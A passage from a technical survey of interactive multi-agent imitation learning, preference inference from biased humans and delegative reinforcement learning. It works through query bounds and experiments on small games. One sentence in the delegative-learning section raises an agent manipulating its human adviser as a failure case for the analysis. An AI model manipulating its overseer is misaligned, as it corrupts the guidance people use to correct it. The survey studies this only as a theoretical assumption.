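where d_{σ̂,φᵢ} is the distribution of states when agent i deviates from σ̂. MALICE estimates the same average by reweighting the log, which is impossible if a state is missing from it. BLADES visits the states and collects new labels there, so the expert's own episodes need not cover them.

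If the final policy's loss is at most ε and the game is u-recoverable, then

R(σ) − R(σ_E) ≤ O(εuH)

The proof uses the three-part split of regret. By the performance difference lemma, the value gap under a deviation is a sum over the H steps of the learner's run, and each disagreement with the expert adds a term of order u. The loss measures disagreement on the same states, so the sum is of order εuH. Obeying is itself a deviation, so the same ε also bounds the ordinary value gap. Tang and colleagues give a game in which the regret gap reaches this order.

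Their earlier ten-step game illustrates the method. The initial clone makes no mistakes on the expert's states. When the first agent plays 2 in both s₀ and s₁, the run enters s₁, where the expert recommends (3, 3) and the clone recommends (1, 1). They disagree at one step in ten, so the loss is 0.1. With u = 10, εuH is 10, above the true regret of 8. Once the learner has the expert's answer for s₁, it recommends (3, 3) there and its regret falls to zero.

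The first step is the difficult one because the number of deviations is exponential in the number of states, as it was for MALICE. In the racing game on a 3 × 3 grid, a player has four moves in each of 72 states, which gives 4⁷², or about 10⁴³, deviations even if the player ignores all recommendations. BLADES would have to simulate each of them in every round.

It would also need the expert's answers along the way. If the expert never randomises, the learner can store one answer per state and reuse it, which saves queries but not simulations. Tang and colleagues did not calculate how many queries BLADES needs or run any experiments.

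### Asking where an opponent would attack

Listing every deviation is unnecessary if a procedure can find the most profitable one directly. Freihaut and colleagues use this idea in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, for two-player zero-sum games with discount factor γ in which both experts play a Nash equilibrium. Their algorithm, MAIL-BRO (Multi-Agent Imitation Learning with Best Response Oracle), assumes access to an oracle that takes one player's policy and returns the opponent's best response.

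Let μ be the learner's current policy for player 1. Each round proceeds as follows:

1. The oracle returns player 2's best response to μ.
2. The learner plays μ against this response and draws one state s from the states that the two policies visit.
3. Player 1's expert names an action a_E for s.
4. The learner multiplies the probability of each action a in s by e^{−η(μ(a|s) − 1{a = a_E})} and rescales the results to add up to one.

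The learner updates player 2's policy in the same way, and after K rounds it returns the pair of policies from a randomly chosen round.

Suppose the learner chooses each of three actions with equal probability, the expert names the third, and the step size η is 1. The probability of the third action rises from 0.33 to 0.58, and the other two fall to 0.21 each. The theorem uses much smaller steps, because an expert who randomises may name a different action next time. Averaged over the expert's answers, the bracket in the exponent equals the learner's probability minus the expert's, so the updates move the learner towards the expert's probabilities.

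In the three-state game from the previous section, player 2 loses 0.001 by entering s₃ and wins 1 there whenever player 1 misses the safe action. If the learner misses it more than 0.1% of the time, player 2's best response is to enter s₃, and the learner can ask the expert about that state. Below 0.1%, entering lowers player 2's expected payoff, so the oracle stops sending player 2 there.

The papers write ε for the Nash gap that they want to reach. To keep it apart from the imitation error, call it g. With S states and at most A actions per player, MAIL-BRO needs a number of queries of order

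S·A² / ((1−γ)⁴g⁴)

ignoring logarithms. The concentrability coefficient does not appear. The fourth power arises in two stages. After K rounds, the average squared distance between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities is of order 1/√K, and the Nash gap is at most proportional to the square root of that distance. The gap therefore shrinks as 1/K^{1/4}, and halving it takes 2⁴ = 16 times as many queries.

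The best-response oracle is a strong assumption because computing a best response normally requires the true rewards, which an imitation learner usually lacks. Skilled opponents who know what they want and try to beat each version of the policy could replace the oracle, but the theorem requires exact best responses in every round.

### Asking where the learner disagrees most

Freihaut and colleagues' second algorithm, MURMAIL (Maximum Uncertainty Response Multi-Agent Imitation Learning), needs no oracle. It replaces the best response with an opponent that steers the game towards states where the learner differs most from the expert. The difference in state s is

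D(s) = Σₐ ( μ_E(a | s) − μ(a | s) )²

where μ_E is the expert's policy. If the learner keeps D small against the opponent who seeks it out, D is also small against the best response, wherever that leads. Finding this opponent is a single-agent reinforcement learning problem with D(s) as the reward, so the game's true rewards are unnecessary.

The learner does not know μ_E, so it has to estimate D(s) from the expert's answers. It asks twice in the same state, receives actions a₁ and a₂, and calculates

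1{a₁ = a₂} − 2μ(a₁ | s) + Σₐ μ(a | s)²

The average of this number is exactly D(s). For example, suppose the expert and the learner both choose between two actions with equal probability, so D(s) = 0. When the expert's two answers agree, the estimate is 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. When they differ, it is 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Each happens half the time, so the estimates average zero. A single answer would not work, because the learner could not tell an expert who always picks one action from an expert who randomises.

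The number of outer rounds is the same as in MAIL-BRO, of order 1/g⁴. Before each update, MURMAIL has to find the new opponent, using a standard exploration algorithm called UCBVI. It must solve this inner problem to an accuracy of order g², because the Nash gap depends on the square root of D. Reinforcement learning to accuracy x takes on the order of 1/x² trials, which here means another factor of 1/g⁴. The total number of queries is of order

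S⁴·A⁵ / ((1−γ)¹²g⁸)

Halving g multiplies it by 2⁸ = 256.

Without access to the rewards, MURMAIL also has to copy the expert in every state an opponent can reach, including states where mistakes do no harm. In the three-state game, it keeps sending player 2 into s₃ while the learner still differs from the expert there, even after entering s₃ has stopped being profitable.

Despite the large bound, MURMAIL reduced the Nash gap in Freihaut and colleagues' experiments on the simplified zero-sum game with a safe action, even when the experts never entered the critical state. Cloning had failed in that case. When the experts did enter it, cloning could reach a small gap with less data than MURMAIL.

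The theory favors cloning over a very wide range of concentrability coefficients. With 10 states, 3 actions, γ = 0.9 and g = 1, MURMAIL's guarantee requires less data than cloning's only if the coefficient exceeds about 2.8 million. This estimate ignores constants and counts one demonstrated episode as one query.

### Exploring before imitating

*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* eliminates most of these expert queries. Freihaut and colleagues observed that MURMAIL needs so many because it solves a new exploration problem after every update. Their algorithm, MAIL-WARM, does all its exploration first and then clones the expert once. The exploration phase comes from reward-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to reach every state it can before it receives a reward function.

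To learn player 1's policy, MAIL-WARM lets the expert play as player 1 and uses player 2 to explore:

1. For each state s and step h, give player 2 an artificial reward of 1 for being in s at step h and nothing otherwise. Train player 2 on this reward for N₀ episodes and keep all N₀ policies.
2. Play N further episodes. In each one, player 2 follows a randomly chosen policy from the collection, and the learner records what the expert does.
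3. Clone the expert from these N episodes.

The learner then swaps the roles to learn player 2's policy. In the three-state game, player 2 receives one of the artificial rewards for reaching s₃, so it learns to go there regardless of the toll. The expert then plays in s₃, and its safe action appears in the new log.

The warm-up produces a log with limited concentrability. If some opponent could reach a state with at least a small probability δ, then no opponent visits that state and takes a given action there more than 2SAH times as often as the log shows. With 10 states, 3 actions and H = 10, this limit is 600, whatever the best response is. The log may miss states that no opponent can reach with probability δ, but no opponent can visit them often enough to gain much. Choosing δ in proportion to g keeps their total effect below the target.

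Cloning from a log with this coverage has the usual error of order 1/√N, so the number of queries is of order

H⁷·S³·A³ / g²

Halving g now takes only four times as many queries. No algorithm can improve on the factor 1/g², even if it can query the expert. Freihaut and colleagues prove this using a one-state game with two slightly different versions of its payoffs. The expert's probabilities differ so little between the versions that distinguishing them takes on the order of 1/g² queries.

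The table applies the formulas to the same small game with H = 10, which corresponds to γ = 0.9. It omits constants and logarithms, which contributed a factor of about 2,300 to the earlier bound for cloning.

| Algorithm | Extra requirement | Queries for g = 1 | Queries for g = 0.5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL-BRO | Best-response oracle | 900,000 | 14.4 million | 16 times |
| MURMAIL | None | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 256 times |
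| MAIL-WARM | None | 270 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4 times |

"Rate-optimal" refers only to the dependence on g. The best possible dependence on S, A and H is still unknown. In this game, MAIL-BRO has the smaller bound unless g is below about 0.002, a very fine accuracy when returns range from −10 to 10.

The published count also leaves out the warm-up, in which the expert must act as one of the players. Each of the S·H targets takes on the order of S³A²H⁶/g episodes. In the small game with g = 1, this adds about 9 trillion expert moves, far more than the 270 billion in the table. As g shrinks, the warm-up grows only as 1/g, more slowly than the published count, so it is no longer the larger of the two once g falls below about 0.03.

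Freihaut and colleagues also ran MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM with ten random seeds in the racing game, where extra data had not helped cloning. Both reduced the Nash gap as they made more queries, regardless of how many states the experts normally visited, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries.

These algorithms extend to more than two players. One player explores at a time, so the number of queries depends on how many actions a single player has, not on the number of joint actions. For ten cars that each choose among three turns, that is 3 actions instead of 59,049. However, the algorithms learn a separate policy for each player, so unlike BLADES, they do not cover a planner that coordinates its recommendations, as a traffic light does.

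### Exploring with features

MAIL-WARM has a separate target for every state and step, which is unworkable in a game with trillions of states. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* replaces these targets with a single measure of novelty, under the same assumptions about the d known features φ as in its analysis of cloning.

One player again follows the expert while the other explores. The explorer's reward for a state and action is

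√( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ )

where Λ is now the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all earlier visits. Suppose there are two features and the explorer has made 99 visits with features (1, 0). Another visit of the same kind earns 0.1, while one with features (0, 1) earns 1. The explorer is therefore drawn towards whatever the data do not yet cover. The learner records the expert's action in each state, discards the explorer's actions, and clones the expert at the end.

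The number of queries is of order

H⁷·d⁴·B⁴ / g²

where B bounds the size of the game's unknown parameters. The number of states does not appear. If every state-action pair has its own feature, d equals S·A and the bound is worse than MAIL-WARM's by a factor of about S·A, so the method is worthwhile only when the features are few. They also have to be adequate, since the guarantee fails if the linear assumption does, however many questions the learner asks.

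In the racing game, the interactive algorithm reduced the Nash gap with both the 288 tabular features and the 80 relational features, the same two sets with which cloning had failed. The relational features record the direction of the opponent and the goal, whether either is adjacent, and whether the player is in a corner or at the goal. The algorithm converged faster with 80 features, as the theory predicts, since going from 288 to 80 reduces d⁴ by a factor of 168.

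### Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four

For larger games, the same paper uses DQN-Explore-BC, in which a deep Q-network learns to predict how much novelty the explorer will find after each move, and its internal layers supply the features φ. These features change as the network trains, so the algorithm periodically recalculates the novelty of everything it has seen. A second network then learns to imitate the expert's recorded moves.

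The experts in both games were programs that play perfectly. Tic-Tac-Toe has only 765 distinct legal positions if rotations and reflections are counted as the same, so the researchers solved it completely and could calculate the Nash gap. Over three random seeds, DQN-Explore-BC achieved a small gap, but a network cloned from ordinary expert games did not.

Connect Four has more than four trillion positions, too many to compute an exact best response, so the researchers instead measured how often the learned policy won as first player. One opponent, the approximate best response, was designed to exploit gaps in the training data. While its position was theoretically lost, it played random moves that avoided immediate defeat, to lead the learner into unfamiliar positions. Once the learner made a mistake that let the opponent win, the opponent switched to perfect play.

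The other five opponents chose moves at random but were more likely to choose those the solver rated highly. Their play became less predictable from level 1 to level 5, where the entropy of their moves was 1.69, compared with 1.95 for choosing uniformly among the seven columns.

| Opponent | DQN-Explore-BC wins | Cloning wins |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 21% | 0% |
| Noise level 1 | 32% | 0% |
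| Noise level 2 | 60% | 5% |
| Noise level 3 | 81% | 21% |
| Noise level 4 | 92% | 40% |
| Noise level 5 | 97% | 54% |

Random moves quickly lead to positions that never occur between two experts, which may be why cloning did badly even at noise level 5. Exploration helped against every opponent, but the resulting policy is still far from an equilibrium. The expert can guarantee a win, worth 1, while this policy wins 21% of its games against the approximate best response and so earns at most 0.21 on average, a shortfall of at least 0.79.

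Elaborate exploration is not always necessary. On a 5 × 5 grid, an explorer that moved uniformly at random did slightly better than the network, and both brought exploitability close to zero. But the network succeeded and random exploration struggled in a game where an opponent could exploit the learner only after a particular sequence of moves, which random play would find about once in 128 episodes.

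### What the queries require of a real expert

All the experts in these experiments were programs, which can answer instantly in any state. If the route planner's developers still had the old program, they could likewise give it any traffic situation and read its recommendations. A human dispatcher would have to answer questions about situations that may never arise.

Suppose the learner asks where the dispatcher would send the other cars if one driver took the short cut. The dispatcher may never have considered this, but the guarantee depends on the answer. If the dispatcher would leave the short cut empty, the learner copies a weakness that did not appear in the log. BLADES still bounds the regret gap, because the expert's own regret is then large too. The bounds for the other algorithms no longer apply, because they require the experts to play a Nash equilibrium.

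The answers also have to come from one fixed policy. MURMAIL sends the expert the same query twice and treats the two answers as independent draws, but a person who remembers the first answer may repeat it. In the earlier example, where the expert and the learner both choose between two actions with equal probability, repeated answers would make the estimated disagreement 0.5 every time, although the true value is zero. The explorer would then keep returning to a state where the learner already matches the expert.

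The query counts in the theory are far beyond what people could supply. At ten seconds per answer, MAIL-BRO's 900,000 queries in the ten-state game would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. MAIL-WARM's 270 billion would take about 86,000 years of nonstop answering.

These bounds describe the worst case, and the experiments suggest that far fewer queries can be enough in practice. In the racing game with 80 features, the linear algorithm's bound is about 3 trillion queries for g = 1, even with H = 5 and B = 1, while the experiments used dataset sizes from 10 to 500. But nobody has tested these algorithms with people answering the questions, and success with few queries in a small grid is weak evidence that few would be enough in city traffic.

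To ask the expert about a state, an algorithm must first bring the game to that state. BLADES, MAIL-BRO and MURMAIL do this by running the learner's unfinished policy while another agent deviates. On real roads, this would mean letting a half-trained planner direct traffic while some drivers deliberately looked for its mistakes. MAIL-WARM and the feature-based algorithms let the expert control one side, which is safer, but the other side still has to try everything it can reach, which at a traffic light includes crossing on red.

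A simulator avoids these dangers and can repeat a rare situation as often as needed. But it must correctly predict how traffic reacts to a deviation, or the learner will ask about the wrong states. A human expert also has to judge a simulated scene as if it were real.

One way to reduce the burden is to ask the expert only when the deployed system meets an unfamiliar state, but the expert must then remain available. Another is to start from an existing log and ask only about the states it covers badly. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* lists this as an open problem. It would require estimating the feature-level concentrability coefficient, and the researchers report that their first attempts failed. They suspect that estimating it may be hard even with a best-response oracle.

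## Learning from people who are not ideal experts

The guarantees so far mostly suit demonstrators that behave like well-written programs, which can follow one fixed policy, play close to optimally and start again after a mistake. People choose between equally good options for reasons nobody records, plan badly in systematic ways, want different things from one another, and make some mistakes they can't undo. Changing the learner's assumptions can solve some of these problems, but the rest require information that demonstrations don't contain.

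### When many answers are correct

Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, one of which must be the demonstrator's. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, doubt that a small class containing the demonstrator's policy exists for much of what people do. A maths problem may have millions of correct written solutions that differ in approach, wording and punctuation. A policy class that contains a particular student must describe all of that student's habits, whereas a reward class need only describe what makes a solution correct. They therefore assume that the true reward belongs to a known finite class 𝓡 and assume nothing about the demonstrator.

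Joshi and colleagues study a setting with a single step. The learner receives a question x, gives an answer y and earns a reward r(x, y) between 0 and 1, which it does not see. It learns from questions paired with the demonstrator's answers and aims to do nearly as well as the demonstrator on new questions. Joshi and colleagues have in mind fine-tuning language models on expert-written answers, with the whole answer counted as one action. A trip request and a complete route also fit this format. The relevant measure of the reward class's size is log₂|𝓡|, which is at most 32N for a neural network with N 32-bit parameters.

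If the demonstrator is optimal, assuming a small reward class is weaker than assuming a small policy class. Each policy in a finite class has an artificial reward that gives 1 to every answer the policy might produce and 0 to all others, so there are no more of these rewards than policies. A learner that scores well under the demonstrator's artificial reward gives answers that the demonstrator might have given, which are all correct because the demonstrator is optimal. But a small reward class does not imply a small policy class, because a single reward that accepts two answers to each question is compatible with infinitely many demonstrators, who mix the two answers in different proportions.

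### How likelihood maximisation fails

Behaviour cloning chooses the policy from a given set that maximises the likelihood of the recorded answers. Joshi and colleagues show that it can fail with either of the two natural sets.

The larger set contains every policy whose answers are all correct under some reward in 𝓡. Suppose 𝓡 has two rewards, one that accepts only the free road for any trip and one that accepts either the free road or the toll road. The first is the true reward, so the demonstrator always takes the free road, which is consistent with both. Maximum likelihood then determines the learner's answer only for trips in the log. A policy that takes the free road on those trips and the toll road on all others has the same likelihood as one that always takes the free road. If there are 100,000 equally common trips and the log has 1,000 entries, the policy that takes the toll road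 on new trips is right at most 1% of the time.

The smaller set has one policy per reward, which chooses uniformly among the answers that are acceptable under that reward. Suppose that for a certain trip, 100 routes are acceptable under reward A and 101 under reward B, with only one route on both lists. B is the true reward, and the demonstrator always takes the shared route. A's policy gives that route a probability of 1/100 and B's policy gives it 1/101, so maximum likelihood selects A's policy however long the log is. The selected policy takes an acceptable route 1% of the time, although always taking the shared route would have been correct under both rewards. Likelihood favours the shorter list because it measures how well a policy predicts the demonstrator's choices, and the length of a list doesn't indicate which list is correct.

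### Weighting the possible rewards

Joshi and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each reward function. In the simplest case, answers are either right or wrong and the demonstrator is always right:

1. Give every reward function a weight of 1.
2. For each question, choose the answer that the greatest total weight of reward functions accepts.
3. After seeing the demonstrator's answer, set the weight of every function that rejects it to zero.
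4. Double the weight of every function that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's.

In an example with four functions of weight 1, two accept only the motorway, one accepts the motorway or the back road, and one accepts only the back road. The motorway has a total weight of 3 and the back road 2, so the learner answers "motorway". If the demonstrator takes the back road, the first two functions drop to zero, the third stays at 1 and the fourth rises to 2. The total weight falls from 4 to 3.

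The learner never finds out whether its answer was right. If it keeps failing under a function, doubling gives that function more influence over later answers, which protects the learner in case its answer was wrong.

The total weight can't increase. Since the learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, the functions that accept only the demonstrator's answer weigh no more than those that accept only the learner's. The first group gains its own weight again, and the second group loses everything. The total therefore stays at or below |𝓡|. If the learner makes M mistakes under the true reward, that function's weight is 2^M, so

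2^M ≤ |𝓡|, and hence M ≤ log|𝓡|

With a million reward functions, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, no matter how many questions follow. A plain majority vote among the functions that fit the data can make nearly half a million mistakes. Joshi and colleagues also let the learner offer k answers and count a mistake only if all of them are wrong. For this they multiply weights by k + 1 instead of 2, and the limit becomes the base-(k + 1) logarithm of the number of reward functions. With a million reward functions, a planner that offers three routes would make at most nine mistakes.

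When the demonstrator sometimes errs, removing every function that rejects a demonstration could remove the true one. The general version therefore changes the weights gradually:

w(r) ← w(r) · (1 + η)^{learner's shortfall under r} · (1 − η)^{demonstrator's shortfall under r}

Here η is a step size, and an answer's shortfall is the best possible reward for that question minus the reward the answer earns. Let D be the demonstrator's total shortfall over T questions under the true reward. For η up to 1/2, the learner's total reward falls behind the demonstrator's by at most

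2ηD + log|𝓡|/η

The best choice of η makes this 2√(2D · log|𝓡|). D can't exceed T, so the bound is of order √(T log|𝓡|). Suppose a demonstrator loses 0.1 per question over 10,000 questions, so D = 1,000. With a million reward functions and η = 0.1, the learner falls behind by at most about 400, or 0.04 per question.

Regret here is meant in the online-learning sense and is measured against the demonstrator, so a careless demonstrator sets a low standard. The demonstrator need not follow a fixed policy, which suits people who change their habits. To learn from an existing log, the algorithm goes through it once, then answers each new question with the weights it had at a randomly chosen step. If the demonstrator is optimal and there are a million reward functions, about 38,000 examples guarantee a gap of at most 1% with 95% confidence. For a gap of at most ε, the number of examples needed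 grows as 1/ε for an optimal demonstrator and as 1/ε² in general.

The algorithm's guarantee holds for every reward function in the class at once, as in the earlier game against a worst-case reward, so the algorithm doesn't have to identify the true one. In the example with the two lists of routes, it takes the shared route from the start, and both functions keep a weight of 1 forever. It doesn't reproduce the demonstrator's habits either. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a class whose only reward accepts every answer. The learner then succeeds without any data, although a finite log isn't enough to determine how the demonstrator would answer infinitely many questions.

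Storing a weight for every function takes time and memory proportional to |𝓡|, which grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version to future work. Their results extend to problems with many steps if the transitions are deterministic, so they don't cover traffic that responds unpredictably.

### Separating wants from planning errors

A learner that only has to perform about as well as a human driver can repeat the driver's mistakes. A planner meant to correct those mistakes has to know which choices were mistakes, and *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) argues that this can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

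They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. An explanation of the behaviour π is a pair that satisfies

p(R) = π

Suppose a driver always takes the motorway, although a side road is five minutes faster. Each row of the table explains this equally well.

| What the driver wants | How the driver plans | Route that would serve the driver best |
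|---|---|---|
| To save time | By habit, overlooking the side road | Side road |
| To drive on motorways | Perfectly | Motorway |
| To avoid motorways | By always choosing the worst option | Side road |
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed rule | Either |

Any reward function can appear in the first column, because some planner produces π whatever its input. The ambiguity therefore remains even if the learner knows what the driver would do in every situation. The reward ambiguity for optimal experts is milder, since watching the same person in several tasks can remove it.

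Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Two short instructions turn a program that reproduces the driver's behaviour into a description of a perfectly rational driver: give a reward of 1 for whatever the program does, and maximise reward. This description is only slightly longer than the original program. No pair can have a much shorter description than the behaviour does, since the behaviour can be computed from the pair. So this empty explanation, on which the driver never errs, is close to the simplest possible.

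An accurate explanation also has to specify which actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this usually makes it longer, though this is a plausibility argument about people, not a theorem. Even if that argument fails, a preference for short explanations can't reliably exclude one in which the sign of the reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back before planning. This reward and planner produce the same behaviour as the original pair and are almost as short to describe, but a system that optimised the reversed reward would pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

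### Adding assumptions or other data

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which don't come from the behaviour and specify what counts as a mistake. The usual one is that people choose better actions more often. It rules out the driver who always picks the worst option, but it also makes every consistent habit count as a preference.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) instead model particular biases, including hyperbolic discounting. Under this bias, a reward delayed by t minutes is worth, for example, 1/(1 + t) of its full value. Suppose someone assigns a value of 10 to a meal at a café and 6 to a doughnut. The café is five minutes away, and the doughnut shop is on the way, after three minutes. At the start, the café is worth 10/6 ≈ 1.7 and the doughnut 6/4 = 1.5, so the person sets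 out for the café. At the shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café, still two minutes away, only 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so the person buys the doughnut. A learner that includes this bias among its hypotheses can conclude that the person wanted the café more, but it has to assume that the plan at the start reflects the person's preferences better than the choice at the shop.

Another approach estimates the planner from tasks with known rewards. If a company pays drivers only for arriving early and they still take a slower motorway, habit explains their choice better than a love of motorways. The learner can then allow for the same habit when it interprets unpaid trips, provided people plan in the same way whether or not someone pays them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea on simulated agents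 with various biases. Learning the planner could beat assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network that represented the planner was inexact, which reduced accuracy somewhat.

People can also explain their choices. A driver who says "I forgot about the side road" supports the first row of the table. Using that remark means assuming that the driver is sincere and remembers correctly, so learning from speech requires a model of the speaker, just as learning from choices requires a model of the planner. This assumption may be easier to defend than one about every route choice, particularly if the evidence from questions, choices and paid tasks agrees.

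### When the model of the person is wrong

Any assumed model of human planning will be somewhat wrong, and how much that matters depends on the kind of error. Many methods use the noisy choice model from the anti-poaching example, in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its value. Skalse and Abate (2023) study such models in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

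With unlimited data, a learner that uses this noisy model infers that the action a person takes most often in a state is the best one there. The inferred reward therefore leads to the right policy in the same environment as long as the person's most frequent action in each state is the best, even if the rates of the other actions don't follow the exponential formula. If habit makes a bad action the most frequent, the learner infers that it is the best.

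Errors about how people discount the future do more damage. Skalse and Abate prove that a wide class of models, including the optimal and noisy ones, can lead to the wrong policy if the assumed discount factor is wrong. Suppose someone is indifferent between a parking space worth 1 now and a better one in ten minutes. If the person discounts by 0.9 per minute, the better space is worth 1/0.9¹⁰ ≈ 2.9. A learner that assumes 0.99 infers a value of only 1/0.99¹⁰ ≈ 1.1. If both spaces are later available immediately and the better one costs an extra 1.5, the person would gain 1.4 from the better space and 1 from the other. The learner estimates a loss from the better space, so it chooses the other one.

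The size of the inferred reward can also depend on very rare actions. Under the noisy model with a sharpness of 1, if a person takes the worse of two routes 1% of the time, the inferred reward for the better route is higher by ln 99 ≈ 4.6. The difference is 6.9 at 0.1% and 11.5 at 0.001%. A change of less than one percentage point in behaviour therefore more than doubles the inferred difference, which grows without limit as the rate approaches zero.

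Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2023), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small biases in behaviour, if chosen by an adversary, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also prove that, under additional conditions on the human model, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so a more accurate model should give a better reward estimate.

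### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A learner with a poor model of the world might correct it through experience, but only if it can recover from its mistakes. In two environments that look identical at the start, a car reaches an unmarked fork and can turn left or right. In the first, the left road earns 1 at every later step, and the right road leads into a quarry with no exit, which earns nothing. In the second, the roads are swapped.

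Suppose the learner turns left with probability q. Its regret over T steps, compared with the best policy for each environment, is

(1 − q) · T in the first environment

q · T in the second

The regrets in the two environments add up to T, so whatever the learner does, its regret is at least T/2 in one of them. That is an average loss of at least 1/2 per step, however large T is. Experience can't help because the learner gets no information about the fork until it has made its choice. If a car could leave the quarry in ten steps, the loss would be about ten steps in either environment.

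Results about learning by trial and error therefore assume that the agent can recover. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) cites a 2009 regret bound of order dS√(AT), up to logarithms, for S states and A actions, where d is the average number of steps a good policy needs to get from any state to any other. In the quarry example, d is infinite. Leike considers a much broader range of environments and studies Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. He proves that this agent's regret grows more slowly than T if the environment lets it recover from mistakes.

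The earlier measure of recoverability, u, is as large as the remaining time here because even a perfect driver can't get out of the quarry.

### Delegating to an adviser

Someone who knows the fork can solve this problem by making the turn for the learner. Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses an agent that can either act or delegate the next action to an adviser and see which action the adviser takes. The agent doesn't know the environment or the reward, but it has a list of hypotheses about them, one of which is true. The adviser acts as if it knows both the environment and the reward.

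The adviser can make mistakes, but it must be most likely to choose the best action, and it must be less likely to choose other actions the more value they would lose. An adviser that picks actions with probability proportional to e^{value} can satisfy this condition. It might still drive into the quarry, but if that would lose 20 units of reward, the odds are about one in 500 million, and they shrink further as the horizon grows.

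At the fork, the agent's hypotheses differ on which road is the trap. If the agent chose alone, it could lose half of all future reward, so it delegates to the adviser. The adviser steers the car past the danger, and the choice of road also gives the agent evidence about the environment. Later, when some action is nearly harmless under every remaining hypothesis, the agent takes it without asking.

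The agent's regret is of order T^{2/3}, which comes from balancing the losses from acting alone against the losses from delegating. Ignoring constants, suppose the agent acts alone only when it expects to lose less than T^{−1/3}. Over T decisions, these losses add up to at most T^{2/3}. Each delegation causes a bounded loss because the adviser is imperfect, but the agent learns enough about the true hypothesis from each one that it needs only about T^{2/3} delegations. For a million decisions, the threshold is 0.01 and each of the two total losses is about 10,000, so the average loss per decision is about 0.02. The general result still holds if every delegation carries an extra penalty, which could represent the adviser's time.

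This regret compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment and reward, which is a higher standard than the demonstrator's value. The agent can meet this standard despite Armstrong and Mindermann's argument because the condition on the adviser rules out the planners that cause the ambiguity. An adviser who consistently preferred a bad action out of habit would violate the condition, so the guarantee would not apply.

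The agent also needs the adviser's knowledge of the environment. If an action is a trap under one hypothesis and necessary under another, and there is no way to tell beforehand which hypothesis is true, no agent can guarantee a good result alone. When the adviser has only beliefs about the environment, the agent approaches the best policy given those beliefs. An adviser with false beliefs can therefore still lead the agent into a trap, as when a dispatcher who is wrong about a fork in the road sends a car into a quarry.

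The analysis also allows the adviser to become unreliable, for example because the agent manipulates the adviser or somebody sabotages their connection. The guarantee then requires that such corruption can be avoided for a long time with little loss, and that the adviser avoids it as if the worst possible policy would follow. The post calls its assumptions about the adviser unrealistically strong.

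### Asking less of the adviser

A later version by Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, lets the agent see the rewards. It covers environments with finitely many states, and the adviser has to meet two conditions in every state:

- It never takes a catastrophic action, meaning one that lowers the average reward achievable over the long run.
- With at least some fixed probability, it takes a nearly optimal action, meaning one whose total cost disappears as the horizon grows.

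Missing a motorway exit delays the driver by a few minutes, and the lost reward becomes a negligible share of the total as the horizon grows. Driving into a quarry loses a fixed share of the total reward, however long the horizon is. The adviser can therefore miss exits most of the time, as long as it sometimes takes the right one and never drives into the quarry.

Visible rewards make this possible because the agent no longer has to learn what is valuable from the adviser's choices. In the earlier version, the agent inferred the reward from the adviser's preferences, so the adviser had to be most likely to choose the best action. Now the agent can measure the benefit of a safe action by taking it. It needs the adviser mainly to learn which actions are safe, and any action the adviser takes is safe.

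The agent uses Thompson sampling to draw a hypothesis for a limited period and finds the best actions under that hypothesis. It acts alone only if it can find an action that the adviser might take under every hypothesis not yet eliminated. Otherwise it delegates, and the adviser's action helps it eliminate hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, a 5% minimum chance of a nearly optimal action and an effective horizon of 100 million steps, the proof's bound is about 12,000 delegations, excluding some unlikely runs.

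The regret bound is of order T^{3/4} instead of T^{2/3}. Ignoring constants, for T = 100 million this is an average loss of 0.01 per step instead of 0.002. The two bounds come from different settings, so the gap between them is not an exact measure of how much a weaker adviser increases regret.

Both versions require the agent to have a model of how the adviser would act under each hypothesis. Kosoy also points out that the weaker conditions are still unrealistic for people, because they assume the adviser already knows how to avoid every catastrophe. The method is therefore unsuitable for using AI to prevent catastrophes that people would not avoid by themselves.

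### Pooling people with different aims

A log from many drivers may not show one coherent aim, even if every driver is optimal, because one may want to save time and another to save fuel. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives each objective its own reward and assumes that every demonstrator is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy improves one objective without making another worse.

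Their Theorem 2.2 shows that cloning a pooled log can produce a policy that is worse than another on every objective, even with unlimited data. The proof uses one state and three actions, which could be routes:

| Route | Reward for time | Reward for fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 1 | 0 |
| Back road | 0 | 1 |
| Ring road | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The driver who wants to save time always takes the motorway, and the one who wants to save fuel always takes the back road. Both choices are Pareto-optimal. If each driver contributes half the log, the clone chooses each of these routes half the time and earns 0.5 on both objectives. The ring road earns 0.83 on both. With a discount factor of 0.99, the difference adds up to 33 on each objective, out of a possible 100.

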